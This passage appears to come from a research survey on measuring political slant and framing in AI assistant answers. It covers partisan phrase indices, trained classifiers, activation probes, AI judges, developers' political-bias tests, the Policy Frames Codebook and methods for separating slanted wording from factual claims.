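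Results from a third method suggest that counting words was not the main problem. Dutta and colleagues adapted the listener measure of Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy to estimate how easily one could distinguish each cable segment from broadcast news by its wording. On the 224 segments where this was possible, the estimates had a correlation of 0.819 with human ratings. The word frequencies for this method came from television, whereas the failed model's weights came from Congress.

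Rozado's 0.80 is for thousands of pooled articles and the television study's 0.225 is for single segments, so the two figures are less contradictory than they look. If a single text's score has a correlation of 0.225 with its true slant, and the errors are independent, averaging about 33 equally slanted texts would raise the correlation to 0.80. But errors caused by topic are not independent. If all 33 answers are about voting rights, they all contain the same misleading phrase, and averaging does not remove the error it causes.

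### Why weights from Congress travel badly

Partisan wording varies with the setting, even among members of Congress. In *C-QUERI*, Rudra, Magleby and Sikdar (2025) collected 16,130 committee hearings and trained classifiers to predict a member's party from the questions the member asked. The classifiers were right 59 percent of the time, 8 points better than always guessing the more common party. Accuracy was close to chance in some committees and over 70 percent in others.

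Procedural phrases, such as those for yielding time or addressing the chair, cause part of the difficulty because they have no political meaning in a chatbot's answer. They are probably not the main cause, because the television study removed several of them by requiring each phrase to have been used at least 20 times on air, and the scores still barely followed the human ratings.

The age of the phrase weights also matters. The television transcripts run from 2013 to 2025, but the weights come from two years of speeches. Even the newer list that Wang and colleagues made from 2021 data includes "American rescue plan", "covid relief bill" and "Afghan security forces", which would be relevant to few answers written in 2026.

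Like the 2005 list, the 2021 list includes phrases that only name a topic. It lists "nursing homes" as Democratic, "money laundering" as Republican, and "federal income tax" as both. Comparing answers to the same question removes much of the resulting error. But the comparison should preserve some differences in topic, because an answer about immigration that discusses crime only because its source did has inherited the source's emphasis.

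Finally, the weights score every text on a scale between two American parties. Rozado cites an earlier analysis that found a similar left lean in model-written policy recommendations for the European Union and the United Kingdom, but that analysis classified viewpoints instead of matching phrases. Rudra and colleagues list collections of parliamentary transcripts from several European democracies that could be used to build a phrase index. Most of those parliaments have more than two main parties, so a scale between two poles would miss many of the differences among them. Rudra and colleagues also cite research that found systematic differences between government and opposition questions in the British Parliament, so an index built there could measure the effects of being in office as if they were ideology.

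### Trained classifiers and model activations

A classifier learns from labelled examples which features of a text go with each side, so it can use more than a fixed list of phrases, but it still depends on those examples. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, trained conventional classifiers to infer from a text whether its writer was a Republican or a Democrat. The best F1 score, a measure of accuracy that counts both misses and false alarms, was 0.612 on arguments from Debate.org and 0.579 on Reddit comments, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. GPT-4o, with no training for the task, reached 0.647 and 0.624, so neither approach is reliable on a single text.

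Dutta and colleagues had better results with a neural network trained on television segments that GPT-4o had scored. The network matched the human ratings as closely as GPT-4o did and cost far less to run on 3.5 million segments. But a network trained on GPT-4o's scores will tend to reproduce GPT-4o's errors.

Another approach uses a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) ran 190,491 tweets by members of Congress through Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta. At each of the model's 32 layers, Tam trained a probe, a simple classifier that looks for a direction in the activations that separates Republican from Democratic tweets. At layer 18 the probe reached an AUC of 0.945, which means it correctly ranks a randomly chosen pair of one Republican and one Democratic tweet 94.5 percent of the time. On tweets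 left out of the training, the AUC was 0.935.

When Tam asked the same model for the author's party, it answered correctly for 64.4 percent of the tweets. Tam concludes that the model's activations contain more partisan information than its answers do. This accuracy is not directly comparable with the probe's AUC, because many tweets have no political content, and a forced guess on those lowers accuracy more than it lowers AUC. The separation also depends heavily on training the probe, since the plain difference between the average Republican and average Democratic activations gave an AUC of only 0.715.

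A researcher could run any assistant's answers through Llama and use the probe's output as a slant score. Tam did not test this, and a probe trained on congressional tweets may work as poorly on other kinds of text as phrases from congressional speeches do. The score may also depend on a text's topic. When Tam broke the activations down into narrower features, one Republican feature responded to tweets about the tax authorities, immigration enforcement, censorship and energy, and a Democratic one responded to tweets about voting rights.

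Tam also pushed Llama's activations along the partisan direction while it was writing. Llama completed "Bernie Sanders represents" with "the progressive wing of the Democratic Party" when pushed left and "the radical left" when pushed right. Other results were less consistent. When pushed right on the effects of repealing Obamacare, Llama wrote that three large medical charities opposed repeal. The direction clearly affects political content, but these examples do not show that a text's position along it measures slant.

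### How far can one trust an AI judge?

The strongest evidence for AI judges comes from the television study. GPT-4o agreed with the research assistants about as well as they agreed with one another. Weighted kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.87 between GPT-4o and the assistants and 0.88 among the assistants. GPT-4o did equally well on segments broadcast after its training data ended, so it was not just repeating material it was trained on. Models from xAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek agreed with the human ratings about as closely.

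But Dutta and colleagues asked for one score covering "language, framing, or viewpoints", and viewpoints seem to have affected it most. They estimated how the score changed with eight features of a segment. Support for Republican viewpoints raised it by about 17 points out of 100, and support for Democratic viewpoints lowered it by about 10. Inflammatory or derogatory language changed it by about 1 point. If an assistant replaced "death tax" with "estate tax" but kept the argument for repeal, such a score might hardly change. Measuring inherited wording requires a prompt about wording alone, and the 0.92 correlation does not validate that prompt.

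Judge models may also share the habits of the models they assess. Rozado had gpt-4o-mini label the policy recommendations in his study, including those by the larger GPT-4o, and it labeled most of them left-leaning. If both models learned from similar text that "estate tax" is the neutral name, the judge won't score the term as slanted when the other model uses it. A second judge helps only if its habits differ. In the television study, the five models differed in the political orientation of their scores but gave the same broad picture of the stations. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that their human raters might share GPT-4o's possible liberal bias. As with congressional phrases, the ordering of the scores is more trustworthy than their midpoint. A constant lean cancels out when one judge compares two answers, but a failure to detect one side's vocabulary does not.

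Accuracy also depends on the topic. When Lee and colleagues combined GPT-4o's most confident judgements about each Debate.org user, it scored 0.750 on political texts and 0.742 on religious ones, but did worse on sport, music and fashion. Llama 3.1 8B was strong and weak on much the same topics, so using both models would not improve results on the weak topics. The models were also more confident when a text contained politicized cultural references such as "Tesla" or "Taylor Swift". Relying on such references may be sensible when guessing an author's party, but a judge that did so when scoring an answer about electric cars would be treating a brand name as slant. Asking for a confidence rating does help, since GPT-4o was no better than chance on the texts where it was least confident and scored above 0.8 where it was most confident.

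### What do the developers' own tests score?

OpenAI and Anthropic both use AI judges to test their assistants for political bias. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, each phrased five ways, from charged liberal to charged conservative. The GPT-5 thinking model grades the answers on five kinds of bias. The two that directly concern wording are dismissing the user's view, for example by putting the user's phrase in scare quotes, and amplifying the user's slant with charged language. The other three are stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than the other, and refusing without good reason.

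On a scale from 0 to 1, OpenAI's older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower. Charged liberal questions affected the answers most. OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's responses show signs of political bias, but that figure covers all traffic, most of it unrelated to politics. The detailed results are for American English, although OpenAI reports early signs that the same kinds of bias appear in other regions.

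Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of requests that approach an issue from opposite sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades whether the two replies are equally helpful, whether they acknowledge opposing views and whether the model refuses. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95 percent for even-handedness and Sonnet 4.5 scored 94, compared with 97 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4. The grader treats words such as "however" and "although" as signs of an opposing view. No criterion covers partisan vocabulary, even though Anthropic wants Claude to prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, so two equally detailed essays could pass even if one used "death tax" throughout and the other used "estate tax".

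Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92 percent of even-handedness judgements and with Opus 4.1 on 94 percent, while human raters in a similar exercise agreed on 85 percent. High agreement shows that the graders are consistent, but they could still be wrong. In Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the largest disagreement was over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one reply merely noted that the issue was complex, whereas Claude rated such pairs as uneven.

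Neither test shows what happens when an assistant writes from search results. OpenAI excluded web search because it involves separate systems for finding and selecting sources. Anthropic describes the system prompts and reasoning settings it used but does not mention search. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports a search test with more than 600 questions about the US midterm elections. Opus 4.7 searched on 92 percent of them and Sonnet 4.6 on 95 percent. The test recorded only whether the models searched, not how they worded their answers.

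### Validating a score before using it

A researcher who wants to score AI answers for slant can check the instrument on a sample from the same assistant, with search switched on:

1. Draw about 250 answers at random from the questions under study. Add strongly slanted examples if there are few, but report the results for the random sample separately, because the added ones will raise the correlation.
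2. Ask at least three people with different politics to rate the wording, and separately the position, of each answer without seeing its sources. If they cannot agree on the wording, no correlation with their average will mean much.
3. Compare the instrument's scores with the ratings across all answers and then among answers to the same question. If the correlation disappears in the second comparison, the instrument was mostly measuring topic.
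4. Edit some answers so that only the names change, such as "death tax" to "estate tax", and edit others so that the argument changes but the names stay. A measure of wording should respond to the first edit much more than to the second. Include names favoured by each party, to find blind spots on one side.
5. For a phrase index, report how many answers contain no listed phrase and leave them unscored. For an AI judge, hide which model wrote each answer and repeat the scoring with a judge from another developer.
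6. Use the correlation for single answers to work out how many to pool, and spread them over many questions. Then run the label-shuffling check from the previous section on the groups to be compared.

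## How are frames in news text defined, annotated and detected?

To measure whether an answer keeps the emphasis of its source article, researchers label passages in both texts with frames from a list, by hand or with a model, and compare how much of each text goes to each frame. Counting partisan phrases cannot show whether the emphasis was kept.

### The Policy Frames Codebook

Scholars used to write a new list of frames for every issue. Work on the death penalty, for instance, tracked an "innocence" frame, about the risk of executing innocent people, which doesn't apply to smoking bans. In *Tracking the Development of Media Frames within and across Policy Issues*, Boydstun, Card and colleagues (2014) proposed a list for any policy issue. They brainstormed categories, tried them on newspaper stories, television news, blog posts and tweets, and revised them several times. The resulting list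 has 14 general categories, called framing dimensions, into which annotators sort frames, plus "other". The names below, and most of the examples, come from a later edition of the annotators' manual, *Policy Frames Codebook* (Boydstun, Card and colleagues, 2020).

| Dimension | What would count in an article on immigration |
|---|---|
| Economics | Effects on jobs, wages or public spending |
| Capacity and resources | Crowded schools, visa backlogs |
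| Morality and ethics | A religious duty to help strangers |
| Fairness and equality | Discrimination against immigrants |
| Legality, constitutionality and jurisdiction | Asylum, visas, whether states may regulate immigration |
| Crime and punishment | Deportations, raids |
| Security and defense | Border patrols, a border wall |
| Health and safety | Refugees, deaths during a crossing |
| Quality of life | Daily fear of deportation, access to food stamps |
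| Cultural identity | Learning English, a town's changing population |
| Public sentiment | Polls, protests |
| Political factors and implications | Lobbying, votes in Congress |
| Policy description, prescription and evaluation | The content of a reform bill and whether it would work |
| External regulation and reputation | Mexico's criticism of an American bill |
| Other | Anything else |

Researchers can nest the frames of a single issue inside these dimensions. The innocence frame, for example, goes under fairness and equality. Boydstun and colleagues place frames from opposite sides of the immigration debate under morality: "We should open our doors to those in need" and "Immigrants weaken the moral fiber of our society".

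An annotator highlights every span of text that evokes a dimension, whether a phrase or a whole paragraph. Spans may overlap, so one sentence can have several codes. The annotator also chooses one primary frame for the article, the one most likely to stick in a reader's mind. It doesn't have to be the dimension with the most text, though it often is. In the first articles the team coded, "other" was the primary frame of at most 1.5 percent of articles on each issue, so the list of dimensions leaves little out.

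Annotators code tone separately, as pro, anti or neutral. They imagine a staunch supporter and a staunch opponent of the policy and ask which would be pleased to see the article. Pro and anti tone can be explicit, when the text states an opinion, or implicit, when the facts it reports help one side. For example, a report that a tobacco company provides local jobs is implicitly pro-smoking.

An invented passage illustrates the rules: "Border agents arrested 40 people near the town on Tuesday. The town's only shelter is full, and its school has no room for more children." The first sentence evokes security and crime. The second evokes capacity and, through the shelter, health and safety. One annotator could choose security as the primary frame, following the codebook's rule on arrests at the border. Another could choose capacity, because more than half of the passage is about shortages and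 a reader may well remember the full school. Both would probably code the tone as implicitly anti-immigration, since an opponent of immigration would be glad to see the strain on the town reported.

If the second sentence instead said that the people arrested had spent the night on the shelter's floor and that several of their children were ill, it would evoke health and safety, and the tone would become implicitly pro-immigration.

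The codebook is also inconsistent in places. A note on security makes security the primary frame for arrests at the border, but a later page assigns arrests of people crossing the border to crime and punishment. In one place, just mentioning an existing law counts as policy, while in another, describing one without evaluating it counts as legality. Two annotators can therefore both follow the codebook and still choose different frames.

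### The Media Frames Corpus

*The Media Frames Corpus* (Card, Boydstun and colleagues, 2015) is the best-known collection of articles with these annotations. Its first version covers immigration, smoking and same-sex marriage in 13 American newspapers, mostly from 1990 to 2012. Nineteen undergraduates annotated the articles in weekly rounds of about 100. Card and colleagues shortened each article to about 225 words, and removed the newspaper's name, the author and the date so that an outlet's reputation would not influence the coding.

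| Stage | Issue | Articles | Annotators per article | Agreement on spans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Immigration | 4,113 | 1.2 | 0.16 |
| 1 | Smoking | 4,077 | 1.2 | 0.23 |
| 2 | Same-sex marriage | 6,298 | 2.2 | 0.08 |
| 3 | Immigration | 5,549 | 2.2 | 0.20 |

The last column gives a form of Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. Stage 3 reused the immigration articles from stage 1 and added more.

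Training became more thorough over the project. In stage 1, the students received little feedback on how well they agreed. In stage 2, they met every week to discuss the dimensions they most often confused. In stage 3, two students coded almost every article independently, and if they chose different primary frames, they met and tried to agree on one. Agreement on the primary frame was significantly higher in stage 3 than on the same articles in stage 1, although only one student had worked on both stages. The codebook had also improved by then, so training may not explain the whole increase.

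*Generalizability of Media Frames* (Daffara, Dattawad and colleagues, 2025) reports that alpha, a measure of agreement between annotators, never rose above 0.70 for the primary frame. If two annotators would agree by chance on one article in eight, an alpha of 0.70 means they choose different primary frames for about a quarter of the articles.

Card and colleagues also report an alpha of 0.78 for pairs of annotators who discussed their disagreements. They gave the disputed articles to the first pair and a second pair, then compared the results. But the second pair could see the first pair's choices, and every article on which the first pair had agreed from the start counted as agreement. The figure shows that discussion settles disputes fairly consistently, but it probably overstates how often two new pairs would reach the same result.

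Agreement on spans is much lower, partly because the measure squares the length of any text that only one annotator marked. Two students coded the same 2006 *Denver Post* editorial on immigration, and both found a reference to cultural identity in the same sentence. One started the span 50 characters earlier, which added 2,500 to the measured disagreement. They agreed exactly on which parts were economic, but one coded a sentence on the arguments of critics of illegal immigration as policy and the other coded it as public opinion.

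Card and colleagues think some of this disagreement reflects differences in how readers understand a text. In *Framing Migration News with LLMs*, Alonso del Barrio, Wen and Gatica-Perez (2026) asked ten new readers to choose primary frames for ten of the corpus's immigration articles. Each article received three to six different primary frames, and for one article no reader chose the frame assigned in the corpus.

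When comparing an AI answer with its source, the number of frames each student tends to find matters as much as how well the students agree. One student found an average of 2.0 frames per article and another found 3.7. If the second had coded the source and the first the answer, the answer would seem to have lost nearly two frames even if it were a copy of the source. The same person or model should therefore code both texts, without knowing which is which. A researcher should also have some texts coded twice, because a difference between source and answer means little unless it is larger than the difference between two codings of the same text.

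### From topic models to language models

Early attempts to detect frames automatically relied on topic models, according to the survey *Structuring the Space of Perspectives* (2026). A topic model groups words that tend to occur together into lists of keywords, without a definition of a frame. *Computational frame analysis revisited* (Kunjar, Smith and colleagues, 2025) applied a modern topic model to 2,224 articles about the 2022 US mpox epidemic. The model's topics overlapped with four of the seven frames human readers had found, but a list of keywords doesn't include the cause, judgement or remedy that make up a frame.

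Researchers then turned to trained classifiers. In 2014 Boydstun and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each dimension and issue, using only which words an article contained. All of the classifiers beat chance, and they worked best on the most common dimensions. Later classifiers started from neural networks such as BERT, which take word order and context into account. Language models then let researchers skip this training and put the definitions in a prompt. Alonso del Barrio and colleagues report that models in early studies of this kind typically matched human labels 40 to 50 percent of the time.

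Daffara and colleagues recently trained a classifier on an expanded Media Frames Corpus of about 31,000 articles, which also covers gun control, the death penalty and climate change. The classifier identified the correct primary frame in 67 percent of the test articles, compared with 46 percent for GPT-4o, which was given only the frame definitions. On 300 Brazilian news articles, GPT-4o did better, scoring 59 percent to the classifier's 53 percent. AI answers also differ from the newspaper articles in the corpus, so a classifier trained on it may lose accuracy on them too.

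Accuracy also depends on how common each frame is in the test sample. Alonso del Barrio and colleagues had Llama 3 8B explain its reasoning step by step before choosing a frame. Its choice matched the corpus label for 42 percent of articles in a random sample, but for only 36 percent in a sample with 50 articles from each of the 14 dimensions. It labelled 17 of the 50 policy articles in the second sample as political. Human readers still rated its explanations at about 4 out of 5, so a plausible explanation is weak evidence that the label is right.

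In the mpox study, the frames were specific to the epidemic, such as "public health failure". Two human coders reached a kappa of 0.57 when they first coded 100 articles and 0.84 after discussing their differences. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4, reached 0.63 against the final labels of one of the coders. Its results ranged from 0.95 for a frame about racial disparities and the name "monkeypox" to 0.42 for one about preparing for epidemics. The models did worst on the frames that the coders had also found difficult at first. Daffara and colleagues found that GPT-4o was most accurate on the dimensions where the corpus's annotators had agreed most, although it had no training on their labels. Vague definitions seem to make labelling harder for both people and models.

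The best models of late 2026 may do better than Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, which are well behind them. But a stronger model cannot match human labels much more closely than people match one another, and people still disagree. *Uncovering Temporal Framing in the News* (2026) reports average agreement between annotators (alpha) of 0.49 in English and 0.59 in German for eight frames about time.

A model can seem to exceed this limit if annotators settle their disagreements before it is scored. In *Threat Amplified, Blame Restrained* (2026), two people labelled 153 news items about a measles outbreak in Bangladesh for features such as blame and reassurance, with a kappa of 0.48. A third person settled all 67 disagreements by applying the codebook's rules, and a language model's agreement with the settled labels was 0.89. The model applied the written rules much as the third person did, but ordinary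 readers might not see blame in the same places.

Disagreement between language models annotating the same text is a good sign that the text is ambiguous. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), experts agreed with one another 93 percent of the time on texts where the models agreed, and 60 percent of the time where the models disagreed. Agreement between models is harder to interpret. In *Framing by Wording, Framing by Selection* (2026), an audit of French headlines, the kappa for threat framing was 0.62 among three models and 0.61 among human coders, but only 0.49 between the models and the humans, so the models probably make some of the same errors.

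The same audit includes a headline in which a politician objects to Prime Minister François Bayrou's phrase about a "sense of submersion" by migrants. All three models labelled the headline as threat framing, although the newspaper was only quoting the phrase. As with partisan phrases, a researcher using such labels would have to record separately whether the wording is quoted.

### Three errors to check for

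In *Listening Between the Lines*, Gupta, Saxena and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3 8B to sort podcast transcripts into six frames and list the key phrases behind each label. An expert then checked 600 of the labels, 100 for each frame. The "social" labels were correct 76 percent of the time, but the "legal" labels only 32 percent.

Some of the key phrases the model returned were not in the transcripts. It labelled a passage about the benefits of certain crops as legal and gave "law", "regulation" and "court" as evidence, though none of these words appeared in it. Sometimes it returned "phrase1" and "phrase2", the placeholders from the prompt. These errors are easy to catch by searching the text for each phrase and rejecting any label whose evidence is missing.

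In other cases every key phrase came from the first 50 words of the passage. This could distort a comparison between a long article and a short answer, because the model might code all of the answer but only the opening of the article. A frame that the answer took from the article's last paragraph would then look like the assistant's own addition. Coding both texts one paragraph at a time makes this error less likely.

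In the third error, the model followed the usual associations of words instead of the prompt's definition of the frame. One speaker described the pleasure of flying an old military plane, and the model chose "security" because of the words "aircraft" and "war birds", although the prompt defined that frame in terms of safety, threats and protection. A model might similarly code every sentence with the word "tax" as economic, even one about whether it is fair to tax people at death. This error is harder to catch because the key phrases really are in the text, so searching for them would not help. The researcher has to write test sentences that use a dimension's typical words for another purpose and see which label the model chooses.

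Gupta and colleagues trained a small BERT classifier on the 600 corrected passages, and it did better on most frames, though the test set was small. Larger language models may make these errors less often, but the checks are easy enough to run on any model.

### Comparing an answer with its source

To compare texts, a researcher first calculates each text's frame distribution, which is the share of its codes that belongs to each dimension. The researcher can count coded sentences, or have a model rate each frame's prominence and divide each rating by the total. In *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries* (2026), GPT-5 mini rated the prominence of frames in 1,000 articles from 0 to 1 and identified an average of 3.72 frames per article.

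Let p be a dimension's share of the source and q its share of the answer. A simple distance between the two distributions is:

D = ½ Σ |p − q|

The sum runs over all dimensions. D is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the texts have no dimension in common. A value of 0.3 means 30 percent of the answer's codes would have to move to another dimension to match the source. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which Rozado used for phrases, would also work, but D is easier to interpret.

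Suppose an assistant uses an article favouring repeal of the estate tax to answer a question about the tax, and that the article has 20 codes and the answer has 8.

| Dimension | Source codes | p | Answer codes | q | Difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 10 | 0.50 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.25 | Kept |
| Fairness | 5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.125 | Kept |
| Quality of life | 3 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | Dropped |
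| Political factors | 2 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | Dropped |
| Policy | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.125 | Added |

The differences add up to 0.75, so D is 0.375. The answer kept two frames, dropped two and added one. If the article's primary frame was economics, the answer kept it and gave it more space than the article did.

Much of this distance could be due to the answer's length. If its eight codes were drawn at random from the article's distribution, D would still average about 0.22. The draw would include nothing on political factors 43 percent of the time and nothing on quality of life 27 percent of the time. Counts of dropped frames are therefore unreliable for a single short answer and useful only over many answers. The added policy frame cannot come from a random draw, since the article has no policy codes, but it is only one of the answer's eight codes and could easily be an annotation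 error.

A small distance does not prove that the answer inherited its framing from the article, since an answer about a tax might be mostly economic even without the article. The shares also don't reflect order, so an answer that opens with the family farm can have the same distribution as one that mentions it last. This is a reason to also record the primary frame or the frame of the first paragraph.

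### Does a dimension show which side a text favours?

Critics object that general dimensions record what a text talks about but not which side it takes. An article for repealing the estate tax might argue that the tax destroys family businesses and is unfair to people who have already paid tax on their savings. An article against repeal might argue that the tax raises revenue and that untaxed inheritance is unfair to people who inherit nothing. Both articles are about economics and fairness, so D between them could be zero. An assistant could therefore reverse its source's argument without changing the frame distribution.

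*Weakly Supervised Learning of Nuanced Frames for Analyzing Polarization in News Media* (2020) describes this problem in real news, where both sides use the economic frame to promote opposite views. *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries* uses this overlap by having a model write a left-leaning and a right-leaning search query about the same article, both with the same frame. The tool in *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) has a frame classifier with nine categories and shows the frames to users under the label "Topic".

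The dimensions are still useful despite this objection. Card and colleagues point out that advocates on both sides of the same-sex marriage debate may try to control whether people see the issue as a matter of politics, law or ethics. If a source discusses immigration only as a security problem and the answer does the same, the reader misses the economic and moral sides of the issue, whatever position the answer takes. But we can't tell from the dimension alone whether the answer leans left or right.

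One remedy is to combine each frame with its tone, so that "economics, for repeal" and "economics, against repeal" count as different categories. If every code in one of the two estate-tax articles is for repeal and every code in the other is against it, D rises from 0 to 1.

Tone codes also have problems. In the study of measles coverage, two people labelling sentiment as positive, neutral or negative had a kappa of only 0.37, which rose to 0.78 when the labels were reduced to two. They mostly disagreed over whether an item was neutral or positive, and many people want AI answers to be neutral. Some of the codebook's tone rules are also lopsided. For tweets, it treats Trump's immigration policy as anti-immigration at face value, but Obama's as neutral unless the tweet gives specifics. Implicit tone depends on whom the facts help, so an answer that accurately reports an unwelcome fact can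 get the same tone code as one that argues a case.

The other remedy is to use issue-specific frames. Daffara and colleagues describe earlier work by Mendelsohn and colleagues on immigration, in which the general cultural identity frame leaned only slightly liberal. The researchers then divided it into a clearly liberal frame, immigrants as a source of cultural diversity, and a clearly conservative one, immigrants as a threat to national cohesion. *Narrative Media Framing in Political Discourse* (2025) reports a similar contrast in 100 articles on climate change. Most articles from right-leaning outlets, but none from left-leaning outlets, told a story that worked against resolving the climate crisis. These stories had little systematic connection with the general frames in the same articles.

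Issue-specific frames take more work because each issue needs its own list. Kunjar and colleagues had a language model list frames for the mpox articles, and its 11 frames matched five of the seven that human readers had found. But frames that looked alike could still differ in meaning. The model's "global health cooperation" was about obstacles to health care around the world, while the readers' "global relations" included arguments for putting national interests first. When the same model coded articles with each list, the labels differed.

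Issue-specific frames are usually worth the effort when comparing one answer with its source, because both texts cover the same issue and the researcher needs to know whose account of it the answer kept. General dimensions with tone are more practical for a study that pools answers on dozens of issues, because it needs categories that apply to all of them. Researchers can report both by nesting the specific frames inside the dimensions, as the codebook allows.

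## How can slanted wording be told apart from the claims it carries?

An assistant's answer may resemble an article by an opponent of the estate tax because it borrows the article's vocabulary, such as "death tax", or because it repeats the article's facts, such as the top rate, in words that either side would use. Only the borrowed vocabulary is slant in wording. If the article's author chose the facts to favour repeal, repeating them can still tilt the answer, but that is slant in selection.

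Counting partisan phrases does not separate slanted wording from the claims it carries, because the lists of phrases include names of subjects, such as "natural gas", as well as rival names for the same thing, such as "death tax" for the estate tax.

### Different names for the same thing

In *Are "Undocumented Workers" the Same as "Illegal Aliens"?*, Webson, Chen and colleagues (2020) tried to separate what a political phrase refers to (its denotation) from what it suggests about that thing (its connotation). A reporter who calls the left wing of the Democratic Party "radicals" instead of "progressives" refers to the same people but suggests a different view of their policies.

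Webson and colleagues started with word vectors, which a program calculates from the words that tend to appear near each phrase. These vectors mix denotation and connotation, so phrases can end up close together because they concern the same policy or because the same party uses them. The researchers trained a network to turn each vector into two new ones. The denotation vector was meant to let a classifier identify the bill or policy topic a speaker was discussing but not the speaker's party, and the connotation vector was meant to do the reverse. Together, the two vectors also had to hold enough information to rebuild the original.

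The method worked well for "estate tax" and "death tax". In vectors made from congressional speeches between 1981 and 2011, the two names had a similarity of 0.89, where 1 is the maximum. When the network learned from the titles of bills, their similarity rose to 0.94 in denotation and fell to 0.13 in connotation. The method worked less well for "undocumented workers" and "illegal aliens", the phrases in the paper's title. With the same training, their similarity hardly changed in either denotation or connotation. When the network learned from broad policy topics instead, their similarity fell in denotation and rose in connotation, the reverse of the intended effect.

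The terms in some test pairs also refer to different things. The list of supposed equivalents pairs "trickle-down" with "cut taxes", and "waterboarding" with "interrogation", although most interrogations do not involve waterboarding. Even "undocumented workers" leaves out children and anyone else without a job. A method that treated these pairs as interchangeable would class factual differences as differences in tone.

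In a search experiment, ranking news articles by denotation vectors gave a more even mix of left-leaning and right-leaning outlets, but the share of relevant articles in the top ten fell from 78 to 37 percent across ten test queries. Removing the party signal had also removed much of the information about subject, at least in this version, which had no topic labels for the articles. Each phrase also has the same vector wherever it appears, so the method cannot distinguish an assistant that adopts "death tax" from one that quotes it. It is better suited to suggesting pairs of rival names for a person to check.

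### Words that change the claim

Wikipedia asks its editors to write from a neutral point of view, and they often give this as the reason for a change. In *Linguistic Models for Analyzing and Detecting Biased Language*, Recasens, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Jurafsky (2013) collected such changes from 7,464 disputed articles and classified a sample of 100.

| What the editor changed | Share of sample | Example | Effect |
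|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided term | 38% | "liberated" to "captured" | Removes approval of one side |
| Word that implies a further fact | 25% | "murdered" to "killed" | Removes the claim that the killing was unlawful |
| Subjective intensifier | 19% | "fantastic" to "accurate" | Removes praise |
| Verb of saying | 11% | "claimed" to "stated" | Removes doubt about the speaker |
| Hedge | 4% | "will decrease" to "may have a lower" | Makes a prediction less certain |
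| Verb that presupposes truth | 3% | "revealed" to "indicated" | Stops treating a finding as established |

Recasens and colleagues call the one-sided terms and intensifiers framing bias, which makes up 57 percent of the sample. They call the other 43 percent epistemological bias, wording that affects how true or certain a statement seems. Either kind can pass from an article to an answer. For example, an assistant could replace every "death tax" with "estate tax" and still write that a campaign group's report "revealed" the harm to farms, where a more cautious writer would put "argued". Searching for a list of partisan phrases would miss this verb.

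The table also shows that changing one word can change a claim. "He killed three policemen" can be true when "he murdered three policemen" is false. A measure of pure wording should therefore treat such changes as changes to the claims and leave them out.

People are poor at finding such words. Recasens and colleagues took 230 sentences, each with one word that a Wikipedia editor had changed, and asked ten online workers per sentence to find the slanted word. The workers' most common choice was the edited word in 37 percent of the sentences. A trained classifier identified it in 34 percent. Both had most trouble with terms that are one-sided only within a particular subject, such as "orthodox" in a sentence about Christian theology. The test counted only the editor's word as correct, so some of the workers' other choices may also have been reasonable.

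### Slant in the choice of facts

*In Plain Sight* (Fan, White et al., 2019) distinguishes lexical bias, which comes from a journalist's wording, from informational bias, which comes from what the journalist chooses to include. An editor can usually remove lexical bias without changing what a sentence means. Informational bias consists of background, speculation or side details that sway readers' opinion of someone in the news.

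Their collection, BASIL, has 300 articles in 100 sets of three. Each set covers one event as reported by Fox News, the *New York Times* and the *Huffington Post*. The annotators marked 1,727 biased passages, of which 1,249 (72 percent) were informational and 478 (28 percent) lexical. An example of lexical bias is a Fox News sentence in which Paul Ryan "stood his ground against a barrage of Biden grins". An example of informational bias, also from Fox News, is the detail that Democratic candidates demanding the release of the Mueller report had used their petitions to collect supporters' email addresses. Fan and colleagues note that the same sort of detail would be harmless in an article about campaigning.

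These counts suggest that a test of wording alone would miss most of the slant in news. The counts are rough, because before discussion the overlap between two annotators' passages had an F1 score of only 0.34 for informational bias and 0.14 for lexical bias. When the annotators disagreed over whether a detail was ordinary background, they checked the other two articles in the set and usually accepted the detail as relevant if either article included it. A researcher can check an AI answer the same way, provided the comparison articles come from different sides. The annotators judged how articles treated particular people and parties, so the counts do not measure how closely the wording resembles Republican or Democratic language.

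Bang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Political Bias in Large Language Models*, similarly separated content from style in text written by models. They had 11 open models write 1,000 headlines on each of 14 subjects. To measure content, they recorded which of Boydstun's framing dimensions appeared and which people, places and organizations the headlines named. On same-sex marriage, for example, the smaller Llama 2 model mentioned the Supreme Court nearly twice as often as the average model. To measure style, they recorded whether each headline was positive or negative about those it named.

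The style measure also picks up claims. A headline reporting that same-sex couples now have equal rights is positive about the couples, but it also makes a checkable claim. Webson and colleagues had criticized earlier work on style for mixing claims with wording. "The cafe is great" and "the cafe is terrible" differ in both sentiment and claim, whereas "undocumented immigrant" and "illegal alien" can describe the same person in the same situation. Sentiment is therefore a safe measure of wording only after a researcher has established that two texts make the same claims.

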